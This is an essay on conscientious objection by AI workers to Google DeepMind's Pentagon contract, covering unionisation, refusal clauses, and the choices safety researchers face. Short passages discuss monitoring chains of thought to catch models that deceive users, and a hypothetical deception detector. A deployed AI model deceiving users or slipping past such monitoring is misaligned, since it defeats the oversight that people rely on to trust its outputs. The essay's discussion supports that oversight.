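Google declined on 20 May to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to HR staff who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that settles recognition disputes,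 to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that the vote was expected soon and would cover 1,200 staff, although no date was public.

Management argues, with strong legal support, that even a recognised union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. When the committee orders recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to cover more. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have to persuade or pressure Google to discuss a refusal clause.

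One form of pressure under discussion is a research strike, which JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* describes as a temporary halt to work on core products, including Gemini. It would give some power to researchers who improve the general model and so have no military task to refuse. British law protects strikes over terms of employment or the allocation of work, but not strikes over purely political aims. A strike for a refusal clause would arguably be protected, while one meant only to make Google abandon its Pentagon contract might not be. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer who took part in the union drive, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but that the staff were not close to one.

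### Who can afford to refuse

Liguori is confident because the employees' skills are scarce. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company could not easily replace its researchers, and that it had made no layoffs in years because it was so worried about losing them. They do not expect this to last, and they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

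Most engineers have less leverage. *It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) draws on a survey of 115 people who worked on software and interviews with 21, across five continents, about their ethical concerns. These ranged from bugs to military work to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns, partly because their own positions were precarious. An engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A colleague with citizenship and a year's savings risks much less by refusing the same work.

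A formal right would therefore matter most to people with little bargaining power, since a sought-after researcher can often arrange a quiet transfer without one. But even DeepMind's organisers, who are sought-after researchers, spoke to reporters anonymously.

A non-disparagement clause, which forbids a worker to criticise the employer, makes refusing even riskier. If an objector loses her job, the clause can stop her from explaining why, while the company can still give its own account. Liguori's contract barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. She said she had been prepared for dismissal, but "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *‘Nice face of the devil’*).

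Liguori used AI to route electricity more efficiently, and had no military assignment to refuse. She knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023. In August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave, she wrote to her team urging them to act. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal in April 2026, she stopped work for a time by using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, then criticised the company publicly and shared the terms of her contract.

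Within weeks, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after they leave. Google had also changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but existing employees wanted their old agreements amended too. By December the company was looking into that, Steinhorn reported. Until it amends those agreements, existing employees are relying on an assurance that a later management might not honour. British law already voids clauses that would prevent legally protected whistleblowing, but a former employee who merely thinks a lawful business contract is immoral has no protected disclosure to make.

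In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

### What a refusal clause would have to settle

The conscience clause in Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets medical staff decline to participate in abortions, except when treatment is needed to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury, and puts the burden of proof on the objector. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "participate" means hands-on involvement, so the clause did not cover two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising and supporting colleagues. A tech company might read a clause about "military projects" just as narrowly, so that it protects an engineer told to adapt Gemini for the Pentagon but not one who improves Gemini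 for everybody.

Someone must also decide whether an objector is sincere. Her manager is a poor judge, since he needs the work done. A panel with a union member on it would be fairer, but would still have to question people about their beliefs. Microsoft's support for employees who want to change projects "for whatever reason" avoids the need to judge sincerity, and may be good enough, because an engineer who moves to an equivalent job gains little by lying. Draft boards had to look for liars because an exemption could keep a man out of a war.

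How much notice objectors should give is mostly a practical matter. An objection causes the employer little disruption when it assigns the work but a great deal just before a launch, so a clause could require employees to object early and hand over their work properly. Selective objectors need some latitude to object later, because a customer that was at peace when the project began may go to war halfway through it.

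The employer will then need someone else to do the work. If it reassigns the work to remaining employees, it may fall to colleagues who share the objection but cannot risk their visas. The company may also be unable to drop the task. Breese reports that the Nimbus contract does not let Google deny service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google could hire openly for military work and staff it with volunteers, which would spare objectors but also make their refusal less of an obstacle to the contract.

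A right to refuse doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know what her work is used for. A clause granting that right would also need to require the company to tell staff which customers use their work and for what, and to update them when that changes. Google could not fully meet this requirement for classified contracts, because much of the information would be secret, some of it even from Google. It could at least tell employees that a contract exists and which products it covers.

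## Refusing, staying or leaving: the choice for safety researchers

An engineer who is able to refuse an assignment still has to decide whether she should. The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. The project does serious wrong.
2. My work would contribute to it.
3. Contributing is wrong even if others would do the same work.
4. Refusing costs less than it is worth.

Someone who accepts all four has good reason to refuse. Defenders of military work dispute each of them, though some of their objections are stronger against leaving the company than against refusing a task.

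### Better weapons and elected governments

Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's chief executive, thought Project Maven did good. He argued that accurate image recognition would spare soldiers and civilians, and told NPR that the target would often be a bridge or a weapons cache with nobody near it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist with serious ethical concerns about Maven, accepted that the software could be more accurate than people, who miss things. If they are right, an engineer's refusal to work on such software may lead to more deaths.

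An objector can reply that greater accuracy reduces the harm done by each strike but does not limit the number of strikes. If better software halves the civilian deaths per strike and the army then strikes twice as often, just as many civilians die. Armies probably behave this way in some wars and not in others. Many objectors also think the war is unjust, as Gillette did, and more accurate weapons would not change their minds. Zeiler's argument works best against people who mainly worry that the software will make mistakes.

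Brad Smith appealed to democracy in 2018, writing for Microsoft that the US military is under the control of civilian authorities, including Congress and the courts. On this argument, decisions about defence belong to people chosen by voters rather than to unelected engineers. Taken further, the argument implies that the government is responsible for how it uses a tool, and that the engineer who built it contributes to any wrong only as a taxpayer does. AI researchers also differ from voters in how much they trust the military. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

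But unlike a taxpayer, who has to pay, an engineer can usually do other work. A government's right to decide whether to fight does not entitle it to every citizen's labour, and even conscription laws have exempted some objectors. The law also permits some of what an objector might reasonably fear. American agencies, for example, may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which legal experts cited by Nolan consider mass surveillance in practice. The appeal to democracy is strong against a group of workers large enough to deny an elected government something it has lawfully chosen, but weak against one engineer who steps aside.

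### If someone else will do the work

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case of replaceability in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should probably take it. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to weigh.

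Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone makes no difference. Otherwise, each of a hundred engineers on a harmful project could excuse their part by saying that the other ninety-nine would have caused the same harm without them.

Contributing may be wrong even when someone else is ready to do the work, but a refusal achieves less the faster the worker can be replaced. Suppose a company has promised an army a targeting tool, and the schedule has four weeks to spare. On the day her manager assigns her a component, an engineer refuses to write it. Her replacement will work as fast as she would have. The tool will be late only if replacing her takes more than four weeks, and only by the extra time.

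Suppose a safety researcher refuses to work on a component of an army tool, and the company can take up to four weeks to replace her without delaying delivery. If it needs two weeks, the army gets the tool on schedule. If the component requires rare expertise and the company needs 26 weeks, the tool arrives 22 weeks late. If the army was going to stop using the tool three years after the planned delivery, that delay removes about a seventh of its working life.

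A refusal has less effect when the objector gives notice. If she had told her manager about her objection eight weeks before the assignment, the delay would have been 14 weeks. An objector who only wants to avoid taking part can therefore give plenty of notice, while one who wants to stop the project has a reason not to. Deadlines increase the effect because a company can lose a contract altogether if its product is late. Google faced this risk over the air gap.

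*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) follows Belfield in attributing AI workers' bargaining power to the short supply of their skills, which suggests that some of them are closer to the six-month case. But according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), a current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could replace those who leave.

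The number of colleagues who would refuse also matters, because a company can replace one objector much more easily than fifty. The best evidence is still the survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 31 percent of 524 respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Of the respondents, 59 percent supported Google's decision to withdraw from Maven and 9 percent opposed it. But only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and they were more likely than the rest to work in universities, where turning down a defence project usually has milder consequences.

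The survey is also seven years old. A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covers the public in nine countries, not researchers. In April 2026 someone involved in the Google staff letter claimed "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). However, organisers tend to hear from people who agree with them. Few people resigned over the contract, which suggests that the 31 percent figure greatly overstates what researchers do in practice. The comparison is imperfect because Google's contract covers much more than weapons.

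### Losing influence

Smith also argued that a company which leaves the military market has less chance to shape how armies use new technology. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has made a similar case for staying inside Google. After failing to get DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure, he decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders instead. He told his biographer that someone who is included in the company's discussions can help decide a safety issue when it comes up.

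Smith was arguing against a company withdrawing from a market, and Hassabis against DeepMind withdrawing from Google. A conscientious objector, by contrast, may lose goodwill or a promotion, but she keeps her job and can still argue with her managers. The loss of influence is therefore mainly a reason not to resign, and it matters most to people who have a lot of influence.

### What is different about safety work

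Safety researchers work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Like others who improve a general-purpose model, they may have no military task to decline. Google's Pentagon contract might still create such tasks, such as adjusting the safety filters at the government's request.

A safety researcher who refuses to work on a military deployment may leave it less safe without delaying it. Suppose the engineer in the invented example specialises in safety, and her task is to build a system that detects when a model is deceiving its users. If the company will not release the model until the detector works, her refusal delays the deployment by 22 weeks. If the company will release it anyway, the army uses the model for 22 weeks without the detector. Before she refuses, she should try to find out whether the company would wait for the detector.

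Safety work can also make a bad deployment look acceptable. American psychologists faced this problem after 2001, when some helped interrogate terrorism suspects. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) defended the practice, saying that psychologists helped keep interrogations safe and ethical. In 2015 an independent review found that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethics rules loose, and the association banned its members from taking part in such interrogations. The psychologists may have prevented some abuse, but their presence also made the programme look respectable.

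Safety researchers lend their employers credibility. A lab that employs well-known critics of autonomous weapons seems more trustworthy to recruits, regulators and the public, whether or not the critics have any say over its contracts.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to change the company's contracts before he left. He described the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026. Most of what is known about it comes from him, and he warned readers that they could not verify his descriptions of private conversations.

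In January 2026, after federal officers killed at least two people, Turner began by opposing Google's sales of cloud services to American immigration agencies. The following month, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to Google's own military negotiations. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing a few people it could hardly replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

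Within a day or two, Turner and some friends collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. In March, Turner helped recruit signers for an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders advise a court, supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. By his count, he was responsible for eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures. Dean also signed. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, so Turner may have slowed the deal somewhat.

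He also used vacation days to write a 25-page contract proposal. It required human control over each use of force and ruled out using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation, but allowed missile defence and logistics. A seven-person body would advise on contracts, and each year management would have to tell the AI staff when it had overruled that advice. Turner took the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. In April Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, they passed him to their subordinates and he never received an evaluation.

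Senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. After learning from a Signal group that it had signed, he found he could not keep working there and left without another job. He does not describe refusing an assigned task, so this was collective protest followed by resignation rather than conscientious objection.

One of Turner's objections to the contract concerns safety more than the ethics of war. Many current models write out a rough account of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is one of the best ways to catch a model that is deceiving its users. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that classified deployments will by default have no trained staff reading these chains of thought, because Google cannot see into the networks and the military has not developed the skill. He infers this from how classified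 networks operate, and hopes the military will learn to do the monitoring. If he is right, the armed forces need more help from safety researchers, which complicates a researcher's decision about whether to leave.

### Those who stayed, and Andreas Kirsch

Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with its AI principles. Management described the Pentagon deal to staff as access to commercial models on industry-standard terms. Turner considers this description misleading because Google could not check the requests as it can for ordinary customers. Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He maintained that DeepMind's principles had always been to weigh benefits against harms, and that the benefits had to be substantially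 greater.

Turner replied that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He also asked what Hassabis's involvement had achieved, given that the contract contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. In a version of the essay for Transformer, he conceded that Hassabis's presence might have averted something worse. The evidence is mixed. Bloomberg reported that Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Employees who are concerned about weapons may have more influence on a project that is plainly about weapons than on a general contract.

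The colleagues who defended staying did so anonymously. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff should use "the little leverage that exists" to press for more transparency. Another employee told the BBC that some people were resisting, while others asked what anyone expected to change at such a big company.

Dean left in August. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported his departure alongside Hassabis's move out of day-to-day management. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, whatever the reason for it. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Dean left to start a company in which Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to invest, so his departure does not look like a protest.

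Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal by July. René Mayrhofer, who directed Android platform security, complained that top management made such decisions without internal debate. He also objected that Google had quietly abandoned its climate goals, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, stayed longer. In April he said publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) recounts that he described himself as a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for militaries, so he was a general objector rather than a selective one. By the time he resigned in early October, he was criticising more than the military work. He told the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough to deploy AI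 responsibly in classified settings, or to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future.

Kirsch spent more than five months as an open critic inside the company, which shows that researchers can stay without keeping silent. Staying is easiest to defend when a researcher can name something she expects to change and a date by which she should see results. She could also write down in advance what would make her leave, and show it to a colleague who will hold her to it. Without a test like this, she can always believe that her influence will matter next time.

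One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that companies could sign such deals and then let administrative problems get in the way. Turner thought this was often a smart strategy, but saw nobody in Google's leadership who would pursue it. The same tactic would be a bad idea for an individual safety researcher, because other people rely on her reports to know what a model can do. If she secretly does poor work, they may trust a system they should not.

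### Refusing to build unsafe AI

The same argument for refusal applies when no army is involved. Biddle contrasts Sofia Liguori, who left DeepMind over its military contracts, with a wave of AI researchers who quit because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. A researcher with that fear might refuse to help train a more capable model and ask to work on something else.

A safety researcher's first premise, that the work is wrong, is harder to establish than a pacifist's because the wrong consists of exposing people to a risk, and well-informed colleagues disagree about how large it is. Some of them also think a careful lab should stay at the frontier because a careless one would otherwise take its place, which is the replaceability objection applied to whole companies. The work she objects to may also be most of what the lab does.

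A safety researcher may find it easier to refuse to vouch for a model. Turner expects labs to produce a "safety case" for an advanced system, a document explaining why it will not cause a catastrophe. A researcher who does not believe the explanation can refuse to sign the document. Engineers have done this before. In January 1986 Allan McDonald, who managed the space shuttle's booster rockets at the contractor Morton Thiokol, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger in freezing weather. His superior signed instead, and all seven astronauts died. McDonald did not delay the launch, but his objection and later testimony helped investigators find out what had gone wrong.

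Microsoft's transfer policy and the right to refuse that the DeepMind unions want are both broad enough to cover an employee who thinks a model is unsafe. Google says it has channels through which employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Reporting a danger through such a channel does not by itself excuse an employee from the work while the company considers the report. American workplace safety law lets employees refuse some tasks that could kill or seriously injure them, but it does not protect them for refusing a task because it endangers the public.

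In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes Hassabis's call for a standards body within the US government to oversee the most advanced labs. Both proposals address a problem that refusal does not solve. A lab can replace a researcher who refuses, and a lab that stops on its own may only lose ground to its rivals, but a limit that binds all labs would slow the work.
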